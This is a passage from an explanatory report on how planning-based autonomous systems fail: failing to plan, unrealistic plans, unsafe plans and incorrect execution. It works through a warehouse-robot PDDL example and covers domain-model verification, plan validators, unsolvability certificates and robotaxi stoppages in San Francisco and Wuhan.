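# How planning-based autonomous systems fail: no plan, unrealistic plans, unsafe plans and incorrect execution

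## How does a planning-based system work, and in what four ways can it fail?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Engineers have used these programs in space missions, search and rescue, logistics, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control. A planning-based autonomous system also carries out the plan it finds, often without a person checking it first. A well-known example is the Remote Agent, which flew on the Deep Space 1 mission and was the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, explain that nobody could step in between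 planning and execution, so a wrong plan, or no plan, might have endangered the spacecraft.

### From domain model to action

A planning-based system starts with a domain model, which describes the actions the system can take. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the system can take it, and effects, the facts that it changes. Researchers usually write domain models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The domain model stays the same from job to job, but the problem changes. A problem consists of an initial state (how things stand now) and a goal (what should be true at the end). A planner takes the domain model and the problem and returns a plan, which is a sequence or timetable of actions. An executive then turns the plan into commands and follows their progress, while a monitor compares sensor readings with what should have happened. *Verification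 of Planning Domain Models* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) lists the same parts. *Verification and validation meet planning and scheduling* (Bensalem, Havelund and Orlandini, 2014) notes that planning systems typically include execution and monitoring.

The real surroundings change as the system acts, and sensors detect the changes. *GRAVITAS* (2019), a work on planning for autonomous machines, describes a general scheme in which a controller chooses each action based on the plan and these observations. A planner therefore depends on two kinds of information, either of which can be wrong: general knowledge of what actions do, held in the domain model, and an estimate of the current state, which comes from sensors.

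The Remote Agent followed this cycle. On receiving its start command, the executive put the spacecraft into an idle state that it could hold indefinitely without harm. It then sent the planner the current state and a start time, typically one to four hours ahead, by which the planner had to finish. If a fault occurred that the executive could not repair, the executive abandoned the plan, returned the spacecraft to an idle state and requested a new plan starting from that state. The new idle state might be degraded, for example with the camera switch stuck off.

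The simplest form of planning, which researchers call classical, has a compact mathematics. A state is the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, give each action a three sets of facts: its preconditions Pre(a), the facts it adds, Add(a), and the facts it deletes, Del(a). The system can take a in state s if and only if Pre(a) ⊆ s, and the state that follows is

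γ(s, a) = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

An action deletes some facts from the state, adds others, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is valid in the domain model if the system can take each action in turn and the last state satisfies the goal. A sound planner returns only valid plans.

The phrase "leave everything else alone" means that nothing changes unless the system changes it. *Planning for Contingencies*, a paper about a planner named Cassandra, traces the classical approach to three assumptions of perfect knowledge, under which the world is totally predictable and contingency plans are unnecessary. According to the paper, these assumptions can be useful where uncertainty is small or recovering from a failure takes few resources, but they become a serious mistake where recovery takes many.

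### Kinds of planner

Several quite different programs are called "planners". Task planners work as just described, from a list of actions with preconditions and effects.

Timeline planners suit spacecraft, where many things happen at once and timing matters. The plan is a set of parallel timelines, one for each thing that changes, rather than a single sequence. In the Remote Agent these included the craft's attitude (the direction it pointed), its camera mode and its power. The planner filled the timelines with tokens, which are blocks with a start and an end that represent activities, states, resources or goals. The domain model defined the types of token and the constraints between them, but some knowledge was held outside it, in on-board programs that Smith and colleagues call plan experts. The planner consulted these during its search, and one of them, the attitude control software,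 supplied the duration of each turn. The framework used in *How to model planning and scheduling problems using constraint networks on timelines* (Verfaillie, Pralet and Lemaître, 2010) lets an engineer state properties that are known, properties to verify and properties to enforce. These are easy to confuse, because "the camera is off during a turn" could be any of the three, and treating it as the wrong one will produce a wrong model.

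A motion planner computes a path or trajectory through space from a map and from the shape and dynamics of the machine. Gu's (2022) doctoral thesis on machines that move and carry out tasks groups path finding and task scheduling as mission planning and lists collision avoidance separately. A learned driving planner is a neural network that engineers train on examples of driving to turn sensor data into a trajectory. What it has learned about braking and steering is spread across numerical weights, so engineers cannot look up the precondition for changing lanes. Only task planners and timeline planners usually have an explicit domain model that people can read and verify.

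### A robot, a parcel and a door

A warehouse robot must carry a parcel from the loading bay along a corridor and through a powered door into a store where people may be working. Its domain model contains six actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | robot at bay; parcel at bay; gripper free | robot holds parcel | parcel at bay; gripper free |
| Move to corridor | robot at bay | robot at corridor | robot at bay |
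| Clear the store of people | robot at corridor; door closed | store empty | nothing |
| Open the door | robot at corridor; door closed; door has power | door open | door closed |
| Move to store | robot at corridor; door open; store empty | robot at store | robot at corridor |
| Put down | robot at store; robot holds parcel | parcel at store; gripper free | robot holds parcel |

In PDDL the fifth action looks roughly like this:

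```
(:action move-to-store
 :precondition (and (robot-at corridor) (door-open) (store-empty))
 :effect (and (not (robot-at corridor)) (robot-at store)))
```

The initial state contains five facts: robot at bay, parcel at bay, gripper free, door closed, door has power. "Store empty" is not among them, and missing facts count as false, so the robot has to clear the store before it can go in. The goal is "parcel at store". A sound planner that looks for the shortest plan returns six steps: pick up, move to corridor, clear the store of people, open the door, move to store, put down. No other order works, because the robot cannot return to the bay to fetch the parcel and can clear the store only while the door is closed.

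A safety property is a statement that must hold in every state the system passes through. Here, it is that the robot is never in the store while a person is. In the model, this means that any state containing "robot at store" also contains "store empty". The eleven facts in the table give 2¹¹ = 2,048 conceivable states, but the robot can reach only 13 of them from this initial state. The robot is in the store in three of those 13, and all three contain "store empty", because moving to the store requires that fact and no action deletes it. So the property holds in the model, whichever plan the planner picks. In the warehouse, it holds only if nobody walks back into the store after the robot has cleared it, a condition the model leaves out. We assume for now that nobody does.

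### The four failures

Let D be the domain model, g the goal and p the safety property. Let W be the world, treated as a second model with its own states and actions, although nobody could write it down in full. For a plan π, let D(π) be the sequence of states that D predicts. Let W(π) be the sequence of states that the world goes through when the system carries out π exactly as written, starting from the world's actual state. If an action is impossible in the world, W(π) ends there.

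- Failure to plan: the planner returns nothing in the time allowed, although some plan π exists for which W(π) runs to its end, finishes in a state that satisfies g, and satisfies p throughout.
- Unrealistic plan: the planner returns a π for which D(π) reaches g, but W(π) breaks off or ends in a state where g is false.
- Unsafe plan: the planner returns a π for which W(π) contains at least one state where p is false, whether or not it reaches g.
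- Incorrect execution: the planner returns a π for which W(π) reaches g and satisfies p throughout, but the executive carries out something else, with the wrong actions, order or timing.

When the world can respond to a plan in several ways, the plan is unrealistic or unsafe if at least one response goes wrong.

Small changes can cause any of these failures in the robot. If the modeller forgets to list "door open" among the effects of opening the door, the planner finds no way into the store, even though the real door works. If the modeller forgets the precondition "door has power", the planner still returns the six-step plan when the power is off, and the robot ends up in the corridor with the parcel, unable to open the door. If "store empty" is missing from the preconditions of moving into the store, the clearing step serves no purpose in the model, and a planner designed to find short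 plans drops it. The robot then delivers the parcel in five steps while people are still in the store. Even if the model is correct and the plan is sound, the robot can enter while people are inside if the executive starts the move before the clearing step has finished.

Shrinah and Eder use definitions of this kind for the model alone. They define a plan as a sequence of states whose last state satisfies the goal, and they call a domain model safe if every plan a sound planner can produce from it satisfies the property. This definition of safety covers only D(π), but any injuries would happen in W(π).

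The failures can overlap. Suppose the five-step plan sends the robot into the store and a worker is standing in front of the only free shelf. The robot stops and never puts the parcel down. The plan is unsafe, since robot and worker are in the store together, and unrealistic, since it misses its goal. Failure to plan cannot overlap with either of these on the same request, because there is no plan to judge, but a single modelling error can leave one job without a plan and give another an unsafe one. Incorrect execution starts by definition from a sound plan, but in practice an executive can also execute an unsafe plan incorrectly, and investigators then have to find both faults.

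A planner is sometimes right to return no plan. If the door has no power and nobody can restore it, no plan will get the parcel into the store. If the only way to deliver the parcel is to drive in among people who cannot leave, a plan that reaches g exists, but none that also satisfies p. This is why the definition of failure to plan mentions both g and p. Some newer systems handle impossible problems badly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports on four language models that attempted planning problems 2 to 30 actions long. The agents had information that some problems might be impossible, but they rarely identified the impossible ones, and they used resources trying to solve them.

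### Where the list comes from

Smith and colleagues, writing about the Remote Agent, named only two failures. A planner can fail to generate a plan within its time limit, or it can generate an incorrect plan, one that commands the spacecraft in a way that conflicts with accepted requirements. They added that because the space of possible plans grows exponentially, there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner does not find it in time. Their "incorrect plan" covers both the robot stuck in the corridor and the robot among the workers. They did not need to separate the two because their test campaign only had to accept or reject each plan.

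In a paper they revised in 2020, Shrinah and Eder identify three possible results of a faulty domain model. The planner may find no plan, generate unrealistic plans that will fail to execute in the real world, or produce unsafe plans that could have catastrophic consequences. The industrial setting of their work probably made unsafe plans hard to ignore. They collaborated with the oilfield company Schlumberger, and the University of Bristol's project page, *Verification of Planning-based Autonomous Systems*, describes well drilling as a process in which equipment failures, a poorly understood subsurface and human error can all end in disaster.

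Elsewhere, the same paper gives a different list of three failures, in which a planning system could fail to generate a plan, produce wrong plans, or improperly execute correct ones. Combining the two lists and dividing "wrong plans" into unrealistic and unsafe plans gives the four failures. No published work seems to list all four together, so the taxonomy has no single author.

Recent surveys suggest that it is worth using four categories of failure instead of the earlier two. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns of plans that look plausible but are "unsafe, invalid, or non-compliant", which is close to the same division. *Physical AI* (2026) sorts plans by why they fail and pairs each reason with a response. If a plan violates task rules, the response is rule checking and plan repair. If it exceeds the machine's physical capabilities, the response is replanning that takes feasibility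 into account. If it relies on missing information, the response is to look again or ask a person. An engineer who knew only that a plan was "incorrect" would not know which of these responses to try.

### Where the mistake can sit

The four failures are outcomes, and the same outcome can have several causes. For example, the robot may be in the store with a person because the domain model lacked the precondition "store empty". The model may have been right, but a bug in the planner let it skip a precondition. A sensor may have wrongly reported an empty store, so that the initial state contained "store empty" and the planner correctly left out the clearing step. Or the plan may have been sound, but the executive moved the robot too early. These cases would look the same to a witness in the store, so an investigator needs the model, the initial state, the plan and the log of commands to tell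 them apart.

Shrinah and Eder found that errors in the planner itself have received little study, with the vast majority of effort going to plans, domain models and executives. A plan checker such as VAL is a partial remedy for these errors, since it tests plans against the constraints of the domain model and rejects any plan that the model does not allow. The four definitions of failure do not cover a harmless plan that an unsound planner produces and that is invalid in the model, because an unrealistic plan has to be valid there.

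Errors in the state estimate are harder to check for, because the planner has no information beyond its inputs. *PEACE* (2026), which describes a drone whose plans come from a language model, separates these errors from planner errors. The planner's only information about the scene comes from a stored representation of the world, so a series of bad snapshots can lead to a bad plan even when the planning itself is sound. The paper also lists safety-validation aborts, in which a check rejects an action that would take the drone above its altitude limit or outside its permitted area. These aborts are intended, but the mission still fails. In this report's terms, the planner has produced an unsafe plan and the check has stopped it in time.

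The executive comes last in the chain. Shrinah and Eder write that an erroneous executive could undermine all the earlier effort, even with a perfect domain model, planner and plan.

The domain model still gets the most attention. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017) report in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* that Bensalem, Havelund and Orlandini regard it as the biggest verification and validation challenge in planning. Shrinah and Eder say modelling errors can leave a model inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate, and McCluskey and his co-authors have precisely defined "consistent", "complete" and "accurate".

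A model is consistent if at least one interpretation makes all its assertions true. If the modeller required the door to be both closed and not closed before the robot could open it, no interpretation would satisfy the action, and the robot could never use it. Some inconsistencies are harder to notice. An earlier version of the paper, *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (2016), describes an action that adds both a fact and its negation. This is a logical contradiction, but some planners delete facts before adding new ones, so the program runs without reporting an error.

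Accuracy is stricter. A model is accurate if its assertions are true under the interpretation that the requirements give. This means that whenever an action's preconditions hold in the application, the system can take the action, and taking it brings about the effects. The action that opens the door is inaccurate without the precondition "door has power".

A model is complete if every plan it allows for a problem is acceptable under the requirements and every acceptable solution can be derived from it. If the modeller leaves out the action that opens the door, the model is incomplete because the planner cannot find an acceptable solution.

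The missing precondition "store empty" makes the model incomplete, because the model then allows a delivery that the requirements forbid. The model is still accurate in this sense, since a robot in front of an open door can drive through it even if someone is on the other side. So a model may yield unsafe plans even after a modeller has checked each action against physical reality and found it true. A model can also be complete without being accurate, if it contains a false action that never interferes with the problems anyone needs to solve.

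McCluskey and colleagues add two criteria that depend on more than the model itself. The language must be adequate, meaning that it can express everything in the requirements. Basic PDDL cannot represent time, so if the warehouse door closed by itself after ten seconds, a basic PDDL model could not describe that. The model must also be operational, meaning that a particular planner can use it to find an acceptable solution within acceptable limits of time and memory. A model can be operational with one planner but not another, or stop being operational on a different computer, so planning can fail even when nothing in the model is false.

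### Verification and validation

The criteria also help to distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a model or program meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the model and the requirements fit the real world and its needs. The literature does not always use the words this way. For example, Shrinah and colleagues use "validating" for comparing a domain model with "its specification, requirements or any other reference", which is verification under the definitions here.

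We did a small verification by hand when we checked the robot's 13 reachable states and found "store empty" in all three where the robot is in the store. For larger models, engineers use a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states for a violation of a property. The result is as certain as verification can make it, but it applies only to D. It doesn't show whether people can hear the robot's announcement over a forklift, or whether the sensor that confirms an empty store can detect someone kneeling behind a shelf. It also doesn't show whether p was the right property. A manager might later find that the robot should also have kept clear of people in the corridor.

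Smith and colleagues explained that plans are correct if every requirement follows from the domain model and the planner never departs from that model. "Correct" here means that the plans meet the requirements, so someone still has to check that the requirements themselves are complete and right. For the Remote Agent, spacecraft engineers did this by reading through the requirements in English.

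## Why does a planner sometimes return no plan, and what happens then?

A planner can return no plan for four reasons. The domain model may contain an error that puts the goal out of reach. The job may start from a situation that the modeller did not anticipate. The rules may forbid every option, or the search may run out of time or memory. In each case, the system stops even though a safe plan may exist in the real world.

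### Errors, surprises and strict rules

In the earlier warehouse model where opening the door does not add "door open", the robot can still pick up the parcel, drive to the corridor, clear the store and open the door. Opening the door still deletes "door closed", so the door is then neither closed nor open. Moving to the store requires "door open", which is false at the start and which no action now adds, so no sequence of actions takes the robot into the store. The robot can reach ten states in this model, two at the bay and eight in the corridor, compared with 13 in the correct model.

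Even with the effect restored, the planner will find no plan if a worker has left the door open before the robot starts. The robot may not enter a store it hasn't cleared, it can clear the store only while the door is closed, and no action in the model closes the door. In the warehouse, somebody could push it shut. The model describes every action correctly, but the modeller assumed that each job begins with the door closed. Driverless taxis have the same problem on a larger scale. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities, its cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle".

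Strict rules are harder to repair. Suppose that after a near miss the warehouse manager allows the robot into the corridor only when the corridor is empty. If the model has no action that empties the corridor, the robot never leaves the bay. Driving slowly past people might be safe, but the model has no such action either. An engineer who finds the missing "door open" can simply put it back, but relaxing the corridor rule may let the planner produce an unsafe plan.

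### When the search runs out of time

The robot's problem is tiny, but with 40 parcels and a way back to the bay, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to divide the parcels between the bay and the store. Planners use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, so that they need to look at only a small part of the possible states. The size of that part depends partly on how the modeller wrote the model.

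In *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, Vallati and Chrpa (2019) measured the effect of altering planning tasks to give the planner useless extra work. Each altered task stayed equivalent to the original, meaning that exactly the same action sequences solve both. As a narrative device, they attribute the alterations to an attacker who wants to slow the planner down unnoticed, but the same flaws arise when someone edits a model by hand and leaves remnants behind. Checking the finished plans doesn't reveal the flaws, because the plans are valid.

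They tried three alterations:

- Useless objects: they added 10% more objects to the problem, none of which the job needed.
- A dead-end action: they added an action that the system can take but that makes the goal unreachable. In the warehouse this could be "let go", which frees the gripper and leaves the parcel nowhere. It raises the number of reachable states from 13 to 19 without adding a single plan.
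- An impossible action: they added an action whose preconditions can never hold together, such as one that needs the parcel to be in the gripper and at the bay at once.

They ran five planners on five domains from planning competitions, with 20 random problems in each domain, and allowed 300 seconds of processor time and 4 GB of memory per run. The useless objects usually cost a few per cent in running time. The worst case was 57%, and in one case the planner got 6% faster. The dead-end action did far more damage, especially in Gripper, a domain in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms:

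| Planner (Gripper domain) | Average time before | Dead-end action: slowdown | Dead-end action: change in problems solved | Impossible action: slowdown | Impossible action: change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-BFWS | 57.1 s | ×1.1 | −25% | ×1.0 | −20% |
| LAMA | 29.5 s | ×6.5 | −10% | ×3.5 | −10% |
| LPG | 3.1 s | ×34.4 | −35% | ×16.1 | −20% |
| Madagascar | 7.1 s | ×3.4 | −50% | ×1.3 | −30% |
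| Probe | 45.1 s | ×3.5 | −40% | ×2.5 | −40% |

The slowdowns understate the harm because Vallati and Chrpa averaged only over problems that a planner solved both before and after the change. Dual-BFWS barely slowed down by this measure, but it no longer solved a quarter of its problems in time. Gripper was the worst affected of the five domains, though. In the other four, the dead-end action made planners fail on at most a quarter of the problems they had solved before, and often on none, and the planners mostly recognised and discarded the impossible action. Vallati and Chrpa also built the extra action by merging two existing ones and put it at the top of the model, where they expected it to do the most harm. A simpler version of the action slowed the planners by factors of 1.1 to 2.3 in the one domain for which they give full figures.

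They expect real applications to be affected more than these benchmarks, because real models are more complex, but they did not test this. If they are right, some organisations may have tried automated planning, found it too slow and given up on it when the problem was in their own model.

### "No plan exists" and "no plan found yet"

A planner may return no plan because it has proved the goal unreachable or because it has hit its time limit, and the executive cannot distinguish these cases from the missing plan alone. A longer search or a different planner may help after a time-out, but not if no plan exists in the model. In that case, somebody has to change the situation, the goal or the model.

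Proving that no plan exists is usually harder than finding one. Anyone can check a plan for the robot's delivery by going through its six steps, but a proof that no plan exists has to account for every state the system could reach. A heuristic that steers the search towards the goal is of little use when the goal can't be reached.

Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013), in *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, tested standard planners on six unsolvable problems, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each problem. The planners identified only one of the six as unsolvable. On that problem, a blind search, which uses no heuristic, took 10 seconds, while the fastest standard planner took almost 17 minutes.

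One of the problems the planners failed on looks trivial to a person. A truck that carries one package at a time must bring two packages from A to B along a one-way road, so it can't go back for the second. But the problem also includes a second truck with eight packages and eight locations elsewhere, all easy to serve. Those packages can be distributed among those locations in 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, ways, and a planner can work through one arrangement after another without getting any closer to an answer about the first truck.

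Bäckström and colleagues' own method keeps only a few of the problem's variables, drops every precondition and effect that mentions the others, and checks whether the reduced problem has a solution. Dropping conditions can only make the problem easier, so if the reduced problem has no solution, the full problem has none either. The method tries each variable alone, then every pair, and so on. It took about a tenth of a second to detect the stranded package, using sets of four variables, and no more than five minutes each to detect that all six problems were unsolvable.

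However, the method cannot detect every unsolvable problem in reasonable time. In a ring of variables that all start false, where each can become true only if the one before it is already true, none can ever become true. But leaving out any one variable removes the next one's precondition, so the reduced problem looks solvable. The method would have to consider the whole ring to detect that the problem is unsolvable, and it was meant to avoid checking everything at once in large problems.

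### Certificates of unsolvability

Even when a planner reports that no plan exists, it may be wrong, because planners have bugs. The first international competition for detecting unsolvable problems, held in 2016, disqualified a planner from a whole domain for one false report, to discourage guessing. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) proposed that the planner provide evidence that no plan exists, which an independent program can check.

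Their certificate is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

1. The initial state is in S.
2. No state in S satisfies the goal.
3. For every state s in S and every action a that the system can take in s, the next state γ(s, a) is also in S.

No plan exists if there is a set of states S that contains the starting state but no goal state, and no action leads out of S. Such a set is called a certificate because it proves that the problem is unsolvable. Conversely, if no plan exists, the set of all reachable states meets these three conditions, so every unsolvable problem has a certificate.

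For the robot whose door action lacks its effect, let S contain every state in which "door open", "robot at store" and "parcel at store" are all false. S includes the initial state, and the goal "parcel at store" is false throughout S. Two of the six actions can't be taken in S, because moving to the store needs "door open" and putting down needs "robot at store". The other four add none of the three facts, so no action leads out of S. S contains 2⁸ = 256 states, far more than the ten the robot can reach, but a checker can verify this without listing them, using only the short formula that describes S and one test per action.

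Eriksson and colleagues make certificates practical by representing S with kinds of logical formula that let a program carry out all three checks in time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the task. They modified the planner Fast Downward to produce certificates and ran it with two heuristics on 702 unsolvable tasks, allowing 30 minutes per task for the planner and four hours for the checker. With the better heuristic, the unmodified planner found 223 tasks unsolvable, the modified one produced certificates for 191, and the checker confirmed 155. With the other heuristic, the figures were 212, 136 and 123. The remaining checks failed because the checker ran out of time or memory, not because a certificate was false. A verified certificate therefore confirms that a task is unsolvable, but the unmodified planner reached no answer on about two-thirds of these tasks.

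A certificate also proves only that no plan exists in the model. The robot's certificate is correct, even though the real door can be opened. A person who reads it may notice that "door open" can never become true and immediately see the mistake, but certificates for large tasks are meant for a program to check. *Why Couldn't You do that?* describes a different approach that uses simplified versions of the problem to generate short reasons people can understand. Such a reason may be more useful than a proof to an engineer looking for a missing effect.

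### When standing still is dangerous

A spacecraft without a plan can often wait in a safe idle state. A robot that stops at a loading bay because it has no plan delays a delivery, but the same robot stopped in a fire exit is a hazard. Waiting can also make the situation worse. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road.

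A driverless car can nearly always stop, so when it fails to find a plan on the road, what people see is a stationary car. A car may also stop because it has lost its network connection or is waiting for advice from remote staff. San Francisco officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops that impeded traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

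The best-documented case is the power cut of 20 December 2025, which knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it by hand in the rest. Waymo adds that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion.

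*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way at the burning substation that had caused the power cut, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in. A third blocked a unit on its way to a separate fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

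Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. The city's figure is probably an undercount, since crews in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports about cars. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

The cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it could go, and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. From about 5 p.m. the requests arrived faster than usual and the answers came late.

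A queue like this grows quickly when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. In an invented example, 20 people each answer two requests a minute, while 50 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but SFMTA received most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m.

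The planner could find a way across the junction, but a cautious rule made the car wait until a person answered its request. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no apparent software failure in the cars but an "operational management failure". That seems right about the immediate cause, although the rule that made every car depend on the same few people was part of the design. Waymo's repairs address both problems. An alert now warns staff when requests surge, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often.

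An attacker can also exploit this kind of caution. Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, found that harmless objects at the roadside could make open-source driving planners stop needlessly. This attacker only needs to leave something beside the road, whereas the one Vallati and Chrpa imagine has to alter the planner's input files. The obvious defence is to make the planner less cautious about such objects, but some roadside objects are dangerous, so the difficulty is the same as with the robot's corridor rule.

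The largest stoppage of 2026 happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March, when more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out between the passing cars (*Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg News report that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, The Standard). By July the authorisations were back in force (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

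The police blamed a "system malfunction", a term too broad to identify the cause. According to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a message in one car mentioned a "network issue", and a professor at Tongji University thought a communication breakdown was the more likely reason for so many cars stopping at once. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought the cause could be either a communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms, and suspected that it had triggered a "safe stop" in each car. The simultaneous halt points to something the cars shared, but that could be their planning software or their network. Baidu's taxis returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August, but the company had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

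## Why can a plan that is correct in the model be impossible in the world?

A planner that returns a plan has shown only that the plan works in its domain model. If the model misrepresents something the plan relies on, the system either gets stuck partway through or completes every step without reaching its goal.

Suppose the modeller of the warehouse robot forgets the precondition "door open" for the move into the store. Opening the door then serves no purpose in the model, so a planner that prefers short plans leaves it out and returns five steps: pick up, move to corridor, clear the store of people, move to store, put down. In the warehouse, the robot completes the first three and then drives up to a closed door. A planner that minimises the number of steps will drop any step whose purpose the modeller forgot to write down. A planner without that preference might happen to open the door,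 and the mistake could then stay hidden through many deliveries.

### Other mismatches between model and world

A wrong effect can stop the robot in the same place. The model may list "door open" as an effect of pressing the button when the button only unlocks the door and somebody has to push it open. Other wrong effects let the plan run to its end. If the parcel sticks to a worn gripper, the robot completes the movements for putting it down, but the parcel never reaches the shelf.

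The model may also be right but the initial state wrong. If the door loses power after the last sensor reading, the planner still starts from "door has power", and the robot is stranded in the corridor, just as it would be if the modeller had left out that precondition. The fix in this case is a new sensor reading rather than a change to the model.

A plan can also be impossible because of details that the modeller left out on purpose. The warehouse model has no widths, so the planner will send a 90 cm parcel through an 80 cm door. Every model omits such details, and how much it can omit depends on the job. Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, give the example of a rover that drives up to a rock. It must stop more precisely to place an instrument on a particular feature of the rock than to photograph the rock from a new angle.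 A model that records only "rover at rock" might therefore be detailed enough for the photograph but not for placing the instrument.

Even a careful modeller can get durations and resource use wrong, because they vary. Bresina and colleagues explain that a rover's driving time and power use depend on how much its wheels slip and sink, which depends on the slope and the soil. Temperature changes the noise in some instruments, and so the time they need to collect useful data. A plan with one fixed number for each of these will often be wrong by the afternoon, even if the executive sends every command on time. Bresina and colleagues cite an estimate that failed plans left the 1997 Mars Pathfinder rover idle for 40% to 75% of its time, although they don't say who made the estimate or how.

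### Why a plan validator accepts the plan

VAL, the plan checker mentioned earlier, would accept the five-step plan because it checks the plan against the same faulty model. In that model, the fourth step requires "robot at corridor" and "store empty". Both are true, so VAL updates the robot's location to the store and continues. If both programs used the correct model, VAL would reject the plan at that step, but the planner would not have produced it.

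Bugs in the validator VAL could also make it accept an incorrect plan. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse two facts if their object names gave the same letters when run together. For example, it treated a precondition about the objects "OA" and "OB" as true if the same predicate held for "O" and "AOB". VAL also crashed on 111 problem instances from planning competitions.

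Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a new validator and used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The proof doesn't cover the part that reads the input files. The validator ran about as fast as VAL. It is probably as trustworthy as a validator can be at present, but it would still accept the five-step plan, because "valid" in the theorem means valid in the model that the user supplies. To catch the missing precondition, somebody has to check the plan against something other than the model, such as the actual door or a simulator, which can have errors of its own.

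### Planning with a model that may be wrong

Modellers sometimes know which parts of a model they are unsure about. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets them mark a precondition or effect as merely possible. Each marked item is either real or not, so K of them give 2ᴷ possible models, and the paper assumes that one of these is the true model. Twenty uncertain preconditions and effects give more than a million models.

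The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal:

R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every model Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

If the modeller gives no probability for a condition, the condition gets a probability of ½. When every condition has this probability and the conditions are independent, all the models are equally likely, and the plan's robustness is the share of models in which it succeeds.

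Suppose the warehouse modeller has never visited the site. The door might be flexible enough for the robot to push through when closed. A barrier might also hold the robot back until the store is empty. "Door open" and "store empty" are therefore both possible preconditions of the move into the store. Each may or may not be a real precondition, so K is 2 and there are four models.

| Plan | Neither required | Only open door required | Only clearance required | Both required | Robustness |
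|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip both (4 steps) | succeeds | fails | fails | fails | 1/4 |
| Clear the store, don't open the door (5 steps) | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails | 2/4 |
| Open the door, don't clear the store (5 steps) | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | 2/4 |
| Do both (6 steps) | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 4/4 |

If the modeller is 90% sure that the door has to be open and leaves the other weight at ½, the four figures become 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the two five-step plans are no longer equally likely to succeed. Success here means only that the parcel arrives, so if there is no barrier, the plan that skips clearing the store "succeeds" with people still inside.

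The robustness figure also depends on what happens after an action fails. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a failed action changes nothing and that the system carries on with the next one, so a later action can serve as a backup. In their example, the first action would certainly achieve the goal but may be impossible, and the second is certainly possible but may not achieve the goal. The plan fails only if the first action is impossible and the second doesn't achieve the goal. If each has a probability of ½, the plan's robustness is 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. If the first action is 90% likely to be impossible, robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the system instead stopped at the first failure, it would not try the second action after the first failed, and the figures would be 0.5 and 0.1.

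To find robust plans, they turned each doubt into a fixed fact in the initial state that the planner can't see. Probabilistic-FF, an existing planner for uncertain initial states, could then search for a plan whose chance of success met a given threshold. They allowed it 15 minutes per problem.

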